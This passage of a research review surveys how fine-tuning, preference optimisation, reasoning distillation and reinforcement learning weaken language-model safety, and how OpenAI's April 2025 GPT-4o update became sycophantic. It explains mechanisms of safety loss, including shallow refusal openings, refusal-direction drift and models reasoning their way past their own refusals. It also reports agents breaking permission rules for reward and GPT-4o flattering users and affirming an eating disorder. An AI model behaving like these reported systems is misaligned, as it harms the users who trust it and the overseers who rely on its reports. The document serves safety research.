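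Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, take nearly the opposite view to Kim and colleagues. They derive theoretical limits on how far fine-tuning can preserve safety while adding capability, which depend partly on how similar the datasets are. Both views could be right, since a trade-off may be unavoidable in principle while most of the safety loss in a particular experiment still comes from careless training.

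### Safety in the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers, the models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

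One experiment tested whether the opening words of a refusal could account for a model's safety. Base models, which had received no safety training, were made to start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of unsafe answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. If a model's safety depends mostly on its opening words, fine-tuning can weaken it just by making those words less likely. Harmless instruction data could do this because its answers normally go straight to the task.

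The team itself measured fine-tuning on harmful examples, which changed the first few tokens most. Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence for harmless data. After the two Llama versions with extra safety training had been fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, the researchers made each answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The unsafe rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the other.

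Guo and colleagues conclude that the models still contained their safety knowledge, since a fixed phrase adds none. But in the earlier experiment, the same technique also worked on base models that had never been trained to refuse, probably because a refusal naturally follows an apology in ordinary text. The result therefore shows that the opening words matter, but not that the original safety training survived.

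### Drift in the features behind refusal

Another explanation concerns the model's internal state, the long list of numbers that each layer computes for a token. Du and colleagues calculated a "refusal direction" for each layer:

refusal direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

Earlier research had shown that strengthening this direction in a model's state makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Du and colleagues recalculated the direction during fine-tuning and measured its angle to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and it drifted strongly in the layers close to the output.

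To find out whether drift causes the loss, they added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary training loss + α × change along the original refusal direction

The last term measures how far the training examples' states have moved along that direction, and α sets the penalty's strength. The team tried a mild penalty throughout training and a stronger one only at the start.

| Unsafe rate | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty at the start |
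|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

Reasoning accuracy stayed within about one point of its level under ordinary fine-tuning. The results support drift as one cause of the safety loss, but every model remained much less safe than at the start. The penalty may also help partly by limiting how much the model changes overall, as Kim and colleagues' weight averaging does.

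Several other papers find that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that take speech as input, but the models still detected harm internally. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), this could happen either because harmful prompts activate the refusal features less strongly or because the features themselves change.

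Guo and colleagues looked for a surviving refusal signal by translating each layer's state into the words it made most likely. In the model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the signal for refusal words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and became stronger. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A high figure is unsurprising, because the final state almost directly determines the next word.

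Guo and colleagues brought the unsafe rate back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. They checked the repaired models on MMLU and two other question-answering tests, none of which measures over-refusal. Earlier, Qi and colleagues had less success adding safety examples during fine-tuning. With 250 to 1,000 of them mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsafe rate was still about 20% to 22%.

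### Training examples that resemble compliance

Some harmless examples may reduce safety more than others because they change the model in the same direction as harmful ones. He, Xia and Henderson tested this idea in 2024 by selecting harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal states or in their gradients, which indicate how training on an example would change the model's weights. Training on the selected examples reduced safety. According to Fraser and colleagues' summary, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

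Resemblance to harmful data seems to affect how much safety is lost, but a large loss can occur without it. Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca data with He and colleagues' method and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples least like harmful data. The unsafe rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 66.7%, and for one of the versions with extra safety training, its "least harmful" selection left the model less safe than random examples did. These runs used full fine-tuning, which had also damaged general knowledge, so the result may differ under gentler training.

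Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on versions of Dolly and Alpaca in which the model itself had written the answers. It lost far less safety than it did when trained on the original answers, and with Dolly it became slightly safer after the first pass. The questions and training procedure were the same, so most of the difference must come from content or style in the original answers that was new to the model.

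*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies resemblance to compliance more directly, using harmless requests that a model initially refuses, each paired with a harmless answer. It examines when training on these pairs also makes the model answer harmful requests. This matters for helpfulness papers because a team trying to reduce over-refusal would naturally train on similar data.

These explanations can all be partly right. For example, training on compliant answers could shift the refusal features and so change the opening words of a reply, and larger updates would shift those features further. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) groups earlier work into explanations based on the model, the data and the movement of the weights.

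### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far from that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, which Fraser and colleagues summarise, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code isn't harmless in the way Alpaca or Dolly data is, but a developer could include some without noticing.

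A refusal test may miss safety problems because it contains only requests that the model should decline. A model could keep declining them and still give bad advice or express hostility when a user asks something ordinary. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) includes an example in which a model was asked a general question about an image, with nothing to refuse. After training on a narrow dataset of faces, the model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture. After further training on harmless examples, its answer was judgmental and stereotypical. The judge gave the first answer a misalignment score of 95 and the second 55, although the first looks more like a factual error than a sign of harmful intent, so these scores also need careful interpretation.

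### Would the usual checks have shown the loss?

Several of these studies also ran the capability or toxicity tests usual in helpfulness papers, so their results show what such a paper would have found. In the table, "never reported" means that a paper using only the listed capability tests would have had no harmlessness score to report.

| Study and training | Change on harmful requests | Result of a usual check | Case |
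|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% unsafe | Perspective flagged 0% → 0.3% of the same answers | Reported, but missed it |
| The same run | 5.5% → 31.8% unsafe | Keyword search: 11.2% → 44.6% unsafe | Would have caught it |
| Fraser and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly | Rise with every seed | Average toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests changed little | Reported, but missed it |
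| Fraser and colleagues, Mistral-7B on Dolly | Rise with every seed | Average and maximum toxicity rose | Would have caught it |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama-2-7B on Dolly, standard and better settings | 16.0% and 4.6% unsafe | RealToxicityPrompts: 5.7% and 6.4% toxic | Reported, but ranked the two wrongly |
| Du and colleagues, Llama 2 on reasoning data and Alpaca | 6.1% → 61.2% unsafe | Reasoning accuracy: 41.6% → 66.0% | Never reported |
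| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2% → 44.8% unsafe | MMLU: 68.6 → 65.3 | Never reported |

The Perspective result is the clearest failure of a toxicity score. The tool flagged only one of the 330 answers, although GPT-4 gave almost a third of them its highest harm rating. These were answers to harmful requests, so a test using the ordinary sentence fragments in RealToxicityPrompts would probably have revealed even less. A crude keyword search of the same answers clearly showed the loss of safety, so a useful check need not be expensive.

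In the Qwen and Phi models that Kim and colleagues tested, better settings reduced toxicity much less than they reduced compliance with harmful requests. For Qwen, the unsafe rate on AdvBench fell from 63.5% to 13.3%, while the toxic share on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 6.8% to 3.5%. Under a 5-point margin on toxicity, the two Qwen models would have counted as equally safe.

TruthfulQA scores tracked safety better than expected, given that the test contains no harmful requests. In all three model families, both TruthfulQA scores and safety on AdvBench improved from standard fine-tuning to better settings, and again with weight averaging. The exception was a method that trained on safety data, which gave Llama the lowest unsafe rate, 0.6%, but a lower TruthfulQA score than better settings alone.

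In Du and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning reduced safety more than tests with plainly worded requests showed. Llama 2's average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on plain AdvBench requests, but from 1.01 to 4.29 on one of the adversarially worded sets.

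## Safety after preference optimisation and reasoning training

Most papers that aim for a more capable model now go beyond ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using preference optimisation, reinforcement learning, or example answers from a reasoning model. The safety results for these methods conflict. In one study of AI agents, 84% of the gains from safety training remained after later training for helpfulness. In another, training on mathematics with written-out reasoning raised a model's unsafe rate from 20.0% to 53.7%.

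### Agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness

An agent can cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. When a user asked the model Qwen 2.5 7B to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin, it guessed the new dose and entered it in the medical record. The request came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks. One language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools, and a judge scores the agent's actions from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Counting refusals would not detect this failure, because the agent should help with the request.

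In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected helpfulness training to erase safe behaviour, as it often does in chat models. But the four open models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were already unsafe on ToolEmu despite their developers' safety training. One judge gave them average safety scores between 1.39 and 1.74. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut therefore had to make them safe before testing whether safety would last.

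The training data came from 27 language models' attempts at the tasks. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every attempt. Plaut then built preference pairs in which one attempt scored at least 2 points higher than the other on safety, and a separate set for helpfulness. He trained each model with DPO for safety and then with DPO for helpfulness. Other copies had only one of these stages, had them in reverse order, or were trained on the average of both scores. Plaut trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72, and repeated this with three random seeds, each giving a different split. Each model was tested using the judge that had not labelled its training data.

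The main measure is:

safety persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage did not reduce safety, and 0 means that it completely undid the safety stage. The average was 0.84 at both DPO strengths tested, with 95% intervals of 0.79 to 0.90 and 0.76 to 0.94. Results for individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, almost none of the helpfulness gains remained (0.11 and 0.04).

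A non-regression check on the helpfulness stage would still have shown a loss of safety, equal to about 16% of the gap between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. The result would count as "no worse" only if the check's margin allowed a loss of that size.

The safety gains may have lasted partly because the helpfulness stage restored little of the helpfulness lost in safety training. Across all the training set-ups, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (R² = 0.77 for a linear fit), and the helpfulness stage moved the models only a short way along the fitted line. More effective helpfulness training might have reduced safety more. Plaut also considers it possible, though unlikely, that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

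Another explanation is that safety and helpfulness overlap in this kind of task. An agent that looks up the right dose and then enters it can get full marks for both, and GPT-5.1 averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness with one judge. None of the trained models learned to combine the two, even when trained on both scores at once. However, the combined training used far fewer training pairs. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models. Plaut presents it as a new line of research, not as a contradiction of the chat studies.

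### General preference data

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured an earlier generation of models before and after SFT, and again after either PPO or DPO. They started from three Pythia models and Llama-7B, none of which had received safety training. For all stages they used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Test | Change from the base model | Stage mainly responsible |
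|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Negligible | – |
| Agreement with stereotyped statements | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25% lower on average | SFT |
| Revealing private information | 12% higher on average | PPO or DPO |
| Immoral acts the model fails to recognise | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |

SFT on the preferred answers, rather than the preference optimisation that followed, caused most of the decline in bias and truthfulness scores. SFT also slightly raised toxicity, and PPO or DPO then lowered it again. This is probably because 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains only on the preferred answers, while PPO and DPO also use the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

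The bias and ethics results may both come from models learning to answer "yes" more often. In the bias test, "yes" meant agreeing with a stereotype and counted as biased. In the ethics test, "yes" meant that an act was against human morality, which was always correct because every act in the test was wrong. A greater tendency to answer "yes" would be enough to make a model look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. None of the five tests measured whether models would help with harmful requests.

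Newer preference datasets can also leave safety out. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which proposes a DPO variant, notes that the popular UltraFeedback dataset covers helpfulness, honesty and instruction following but does not address safety well. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that preference data with entirely harmless content can weaken refusals of harmful requests in both commercial and open models. Refusals also fell during the DPO stage of Olmo 3, so this can happen in an ordinary training recipe that includes safety prompts.

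### Thinking on and off in the same model

Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, keeping the weights, numerical precision and length limit the same within each size. The last column includes only prompts that the model answered in both modes.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on | Rise on prompts answered in both modes |
|---|---|---|---|
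| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1.7 points |

The rises were statistically significant in all but the 8B model (p = 0.0535). Missing answers can't explain the pattern, because the models gave a final answer to at least 98% of prompts with thinking on.

This experiment shows the effect of turning thinking on or off, not the effect of reasoning training. A Qwen3 model has been through all of its reasoning training even when thinking is off, so the comparison would not reveal whether that training had made the model less safe in both modes. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation for reasoning generally did make models less safe, with thinking either on or off.

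The effect of reasoning also differs between model families. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that reasoning helped GPT-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air resist stronger adversarial prompts but made several Qwen3 models less resistant. Reasoning multiplied Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by 3.1. The difference may be partly due to OpenAI teaching GPT-OSS to reason about safety rules. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, its training included deliberative alignment. In this method, a model first learns to recall and apply written safety policies in its reasoning, and then gets rewards from a judge that considers safety.

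### Distillation from reasoning models

Distillation trains a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher", usually a stronger model. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning, but when the teacher is a reasoning model, the answers can include thousands of words of reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on that reasoning affects safety. They collected Qwen3-32B's correct answers to 20,480 mathematics questions, then made a second version of the dataset that omitted the reasoning but kept the same questions and final step-by-step solutions.

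| Qwen3-14B-Base | Unsafe rate on HEx-PHI | Answers that rationalise helping | Score on AIME24 (mathematics) | Score on HaluEval (truthfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% | 6.3% | 14.7% | 54.7% |
| Trained without reasoning text | 23.3% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 70.9% |
| Trained with reasoning text | 53.7% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 72.8% |

The test has only about 300 prompts, so the 3.3-point rise without reasoning text could be due to chance, but the rise of almost 34 points with reasoning text is too large for that. Two other base models, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, showed the same pattern. The reasoning text also produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics. A paper that reported only the mathematics and truthfulness scores would have shown only improvements.

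After training, the model often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request was probably "for educational purposes" and helped. Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning teaches a model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. Checkpoints that rationalised more were also less safe, but this correlation does not show which caused the other.

The experiment shows that including the reasoning text caused the loss of safety, since everything else in the data was the same, but it doesn't show how. A model trained on long reasoning also reasons at length during the test, so part of the gap may come from thinking at test time, as in Qwen3. Training on far more text may also have contributed. All three models were base models, so the experiment measures changes in a pretrained model's limited tendency to refuse, not how well proper safety training holds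 up.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared safety-trained models with versions that other developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code. On StrongREJECT, the original models had unsafe rates below 5%, while the later versions had rates of 60% to 95%. When asked directly, the later versions still classified 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe.

To test whether the rationalising contributed to the harm, Yong and Bach used 102 cases they had labelled by hand. They stopped the model's reasoning at a rationalising sentence and made it write a different one, leaving everything before it unchanged. The original sentences raised an internal measure of willingness to comply by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed each measure by 0.2 or less. Strengthening the internal signal for harm after a rationalising sentence also brought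 back refusals.

Their retraining experiment is the most useful for developers. They repeated the training of s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, but added different amounts of safety data. As few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety were enough for the model to refuse more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss on the mathematics and science tests, which don't measure over-refusal. Qi and colleagues had earlier mixed far more safety examples into ordinary instruction data with much less success, so the reasoning in the 50 examples may matter.

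Distilling a model from a safe one doesn't guarantee that the new model will be safe. DeepSeek used 106,000 labelled prompts to train a safety reward model for its large R1 model, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented safety training for the smaller models distilled from R1. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to make models safer in several languages by training them on answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. The trained models became less safe, although o1-mini's unsafe rate was only 3.1%. The paper suggests that distillation amplified o1-mini's small flaws.

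Distilling reasoning specifically about safety has better results, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that student models trained this way can still keep some unsafe behaviour from their base model. They also propose a correction applied while the model is answering, and report that safety gains last through later reinforcement learning.

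### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* gives a mathematical reason why rewarding only correct answers might leave safety unchanged. In its simplified model, ideal training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by a weight, w = exp(correctness ÷ β), and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. The change in safety is then:

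change in safety = covariance of safety and w ÷ average of w

If correct and incorrect answers are equally safe, as is plausible for a mathematics problem, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But the formula treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can also change its answers to harmful requests.

The paper also derives a limit on the change in safety when correctness and safety are related, but this limit can be very loose. If a model solves a problem in 80% of attempts and training raises this to 100%, the limit allows safety to change by up to 50 percentage points.

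The experiments used five sets of harmful requests to compare models before and after training. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the unsafe rate by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1), while supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data raised it by 24.8 points. The results for individual models are less reassuring. The table combines the five sets, weighting each by its number of prompts (1,418 in total), and gives changes calculated from unrounded rates.

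| Starting model | Training | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
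| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that started out helping with most harmful requests. In the other four comparisons, the unsafe rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. The largest rise was in the 32-billion-parameter model, which had the lowest starting rate. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives an approximate 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.4 points for that rise. Nearly all of the rise came from the BeaverTails requests, where the unsafe rate went from 9.9% to 15.7%.

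These results support the claim that reinforcement learning reduced safety much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning did, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. They don't show that safety stayed the same in models that already refused most harmful requests. The comparison of the two methods is also loosely controlled, because other teams had trained both SFT models on different data.

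Yong and Bach's results conflict with even the narrower claim. Their list of models with unsafe rates of 60% to 95% includes UniReason and Nemotron, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning alone. The length of training may explain some of the difference. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* stopped its runs early, while the developers of Nemotron deliberately prolonged theirs. The tests also differ. Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harmful answers (2 on a scale from 1 to 5) and limited the models' thinking to 500 tokens.

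Reinforcement learning can reduce safety more when unsafe behaviour helps the model earn its reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gave agents tasks they could complete within their permissions, although breaking the rules could also earn reward. Before training, the agent completed the task safely under restricted permission in 72.9% of attempts. Training only for task success reduced this to 25.0%. When the reward also penalised violations, it rose to 91.7%, and the agent still did more useful work than before training. In terms of the covariance formula, correctness and safety were no longer independent.

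*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to handle requests for repeat prescriptions and could ask questions before it decided. Supervised fine-tuning first taught it a careful procedure, and two versions of reinforcement learning followed.

| Clinical agent | Overall value | Value in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.386 | 0.151 |
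| After SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After reinforcement learning (two versions) | 0.431 and 0.415 | 0.032 and 0.043 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the agent ask too many questions in harmless cases, which lowered its overall value. Reinforcement learning then made it ask fewer questions and raised its overall value above the base model's, but the agent did worse in high-risk cases than it had before any training. Another measure of high-risk performance stayed at a perfect 1.00 throughout, so a check based on that measure would have missed this decline.

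### Causal comparisons and comparisons of released models

A study can attribute a change in safety to one cause only if it holds everything else fixed. Comparisons of released models usually can't isolate a cause, because developers change the data, the training method and the length of training at the same time.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
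| Plaut, with and without the helpfulness stage | Starting model, tasks and judges | The helpfulness stage |
| Li and colleagues, stage by stage | Starting model and source of data | Each training stage |
| Latif and colleagues, Qwen3 thinking on and off | Weights and prompts | The mode of use |
| Ren and colleagues, with and without reasoning text | Starting model, questions and solutions | The reasoning text |
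| Yong and Bach, retraining s1.1-7B | Starting model and reasoning data | The added safety examples |
| *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, with and without a penalty | Starting model and tasks | The penalty for violations |
| *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, before and after its own runs | Starting model | The whole training run |
| The same paper, its own 32B run against the released SFT models | Starting model | Method, data or length of training |
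| Yong and Bach, released reasoning models | Family of the original model | Any part of the developer's recipe |
| *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, across model families | Prompts and judge | Any difference between the models |

The comparisons of released models are still useful for choosing a model, but a developer can't use them to work out which part of a training recipe to change.

### What could reconcile the results

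Differences between the starting models explain part of the disagreement. If a model already helps with most harmful requests, it can't become much less safe, and almost any change in its answers may look like an improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer under reinforcement learning, while the models that were safer at the start became slightly less safe. Plaut's original models were also unsafe in agent tasks, which is why the experiment needed its own safety stage. Averaging results across models with very different initial levels of safety can therefore hide losses in the safer ones.

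Keeping safety in the training signal also matters. The 50 examples added in Yong and Bach's retraining and the penalty in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* both prevented losses that occurred without them. Plaut's result shows that this isn't always necessary, since most of the gains remained after a helpfulness stage with no safety pairs. But that stage also changed the models' behaviour very little.

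This suggests a third factor, how far training moves a model from its starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured this distance as the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. It tracked the safety reward of Mistral and Qwen models as the distance grew during fine-tuning on Alpaca. A modified form of the earlier safety training preserved more of the reward, so the same distance can reduce safety by different amounts. Plaut's results are also evidence against a simple relationship between distance and safety loss, because persistence averaged 0.84 at both DPO strengths, even though the weaker penalty allowed the models to move further.

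Studies also differ in which parts of a response they score and how harmful an answer must be to count as unsafe. Yong and Bach judged only the final answer, which can hide a change. For Qwen3-8B, a change appeared only when Latif and colleagues also counted harmful help in the reasoning. Ren and colleagues counted only answers with the maximum harm score of 5, so they could treat a moderately harmful answer as safe when Yong and Bach would count it as unsafe.

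A direct comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning would start both from the same safety-trained model, use the same questions and score both in the same way. Ren and colleagues came close by training Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same pool of questions for the same number of updates. They compared the results on nine benchmarks, none of which measured harmlessness.

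## When released models regressed despite checks

A company can use a non-regression check to decide whether to release a new version of a public model. OpenAI's two best-documented decisions of this kind had opposite outcomes. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of its tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. In September 2026 it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it had become less honest and more likely to exceed its instructions.

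### What the GPT-4o update optimised

OpenAI rolled out the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

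During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

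An invented example shows how two harmless-looking changes can add up to a harmful one. A user presents a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. User feedback scores them 0.3 and 0.9. The total reward is:

reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user feedback

Each of the two changes raises w, the weight on feedback, by 0.25.

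| Changes included (invented numbers) | w | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Either one alone | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Training still favours the candid answer with either change alone, but favours flattery when both are made. OpenAI has not published its signals or weights, and the real changes were of different kinds, so the example only shows why testing each change separately can't replace testing the combined model.

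OpenAI did test the combined model. Its review had four main parts:

| Part of the review | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Presumably passed, because a failure could block the launch |
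| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The safety evaluations were mostly designed for cases where the danger comes from the user. With a sycophantic model, the user may mean no harm and still get an answer that makes a bad situation worse. The answer can be warm and polite, so a toxicity classifier would probably miss it too. The eating disorder example fits this explanation less clearly, because OpenAI also tested answers to health questions. The company doesn't explain why those tests didn't detect the problem.

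### Why the user trial was reassuring

The A/B test compared the update with the existing model among real users. But one of its measures was the thumbs-up rating, which was also one of the signals the update had just been trained to increase. A model trained to earn more approval will tend to earn more in a trial whether or not its answers have improved, so the trial was a weak test of this particular change.

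Approval is also a poor measure of harm that affects few people. Suppose that the trial covers 1,000 conversations and that in 20 of them the user is in distress or about to do something rash. These numbers are invented as well:

| 1,000 conversations (invented numbers) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users rate positively | 700 | 750 |
| Conversations in which the model encourages a harmful decision | 1 | 6 |

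Harmful encouragement has become six times as common, but approval has risen by 5 points. Even if all five additional people who received harmful encouragement had rated the answer badly, approval would have risen by 4.5 points. Some of them would have given a thumbs-up, since the model had just agreed with them.

A rating given a few seconds after an answer adds to the problem because it can't reflect what happens when somebody follows the advice. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

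Small trials are likely to miss rare harms that would still affect many people in a product of this size. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of weekly users as 500 million. If one user in 100,000 had a seriously harmful exchange each week, 5,000 people would be affected weekly. A week-long trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one such exchange.

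### The decision to launch and the rollback

Some experts had a vague sense that something was wrong with OpenAI's update, but its test results were good and trial users liked its answers. OpenAI launched it, citing the trial users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision is easier to understand without hindsight. The testers had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. GPT-4o had already received several updates to its personality and helpfulness, any of which could have felt odd to people used to the previous version. If the testers had raised similar doubts about nearly every update that turned out well, their doubts about this one carried little information. OpenAI has not published how often that happened, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was.

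OpenAI watched early use of the updated GPT-4o over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and had not published its weights.

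### Metric, threshold or weight

The April failure began with OpenAI's lack of a launch test for sycophancy. A stricter pass mark on its existing tests would probably have made no difference, because a model can score highly on mathematics, coding and handling malicious requests and still be sycophantic.

A second failure was giving the user trial more weight than the testers' impressions, which were the only part of the review that pointed to a problem. Better metrics alone would not fix this, because there will always be some behaviour that no benchmark covers yet.

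A related weakness was that some tests had no threshold in practice. OpenAI was already extending its tests of hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but it used the results mostly to track progress over time rather than to block launches, so even a large drop in score did not require any action.

OpenAI's announced changes addressed all of these problems. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It promised to consider blocking releases over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality issues, and to act on indirect measurements or expert judgement even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial in some cases to users who want to give direct feedback. The promise to act on expert judgement is the hardest for outsiders to verify, because a company can always describe the concerns it overrode as minor.

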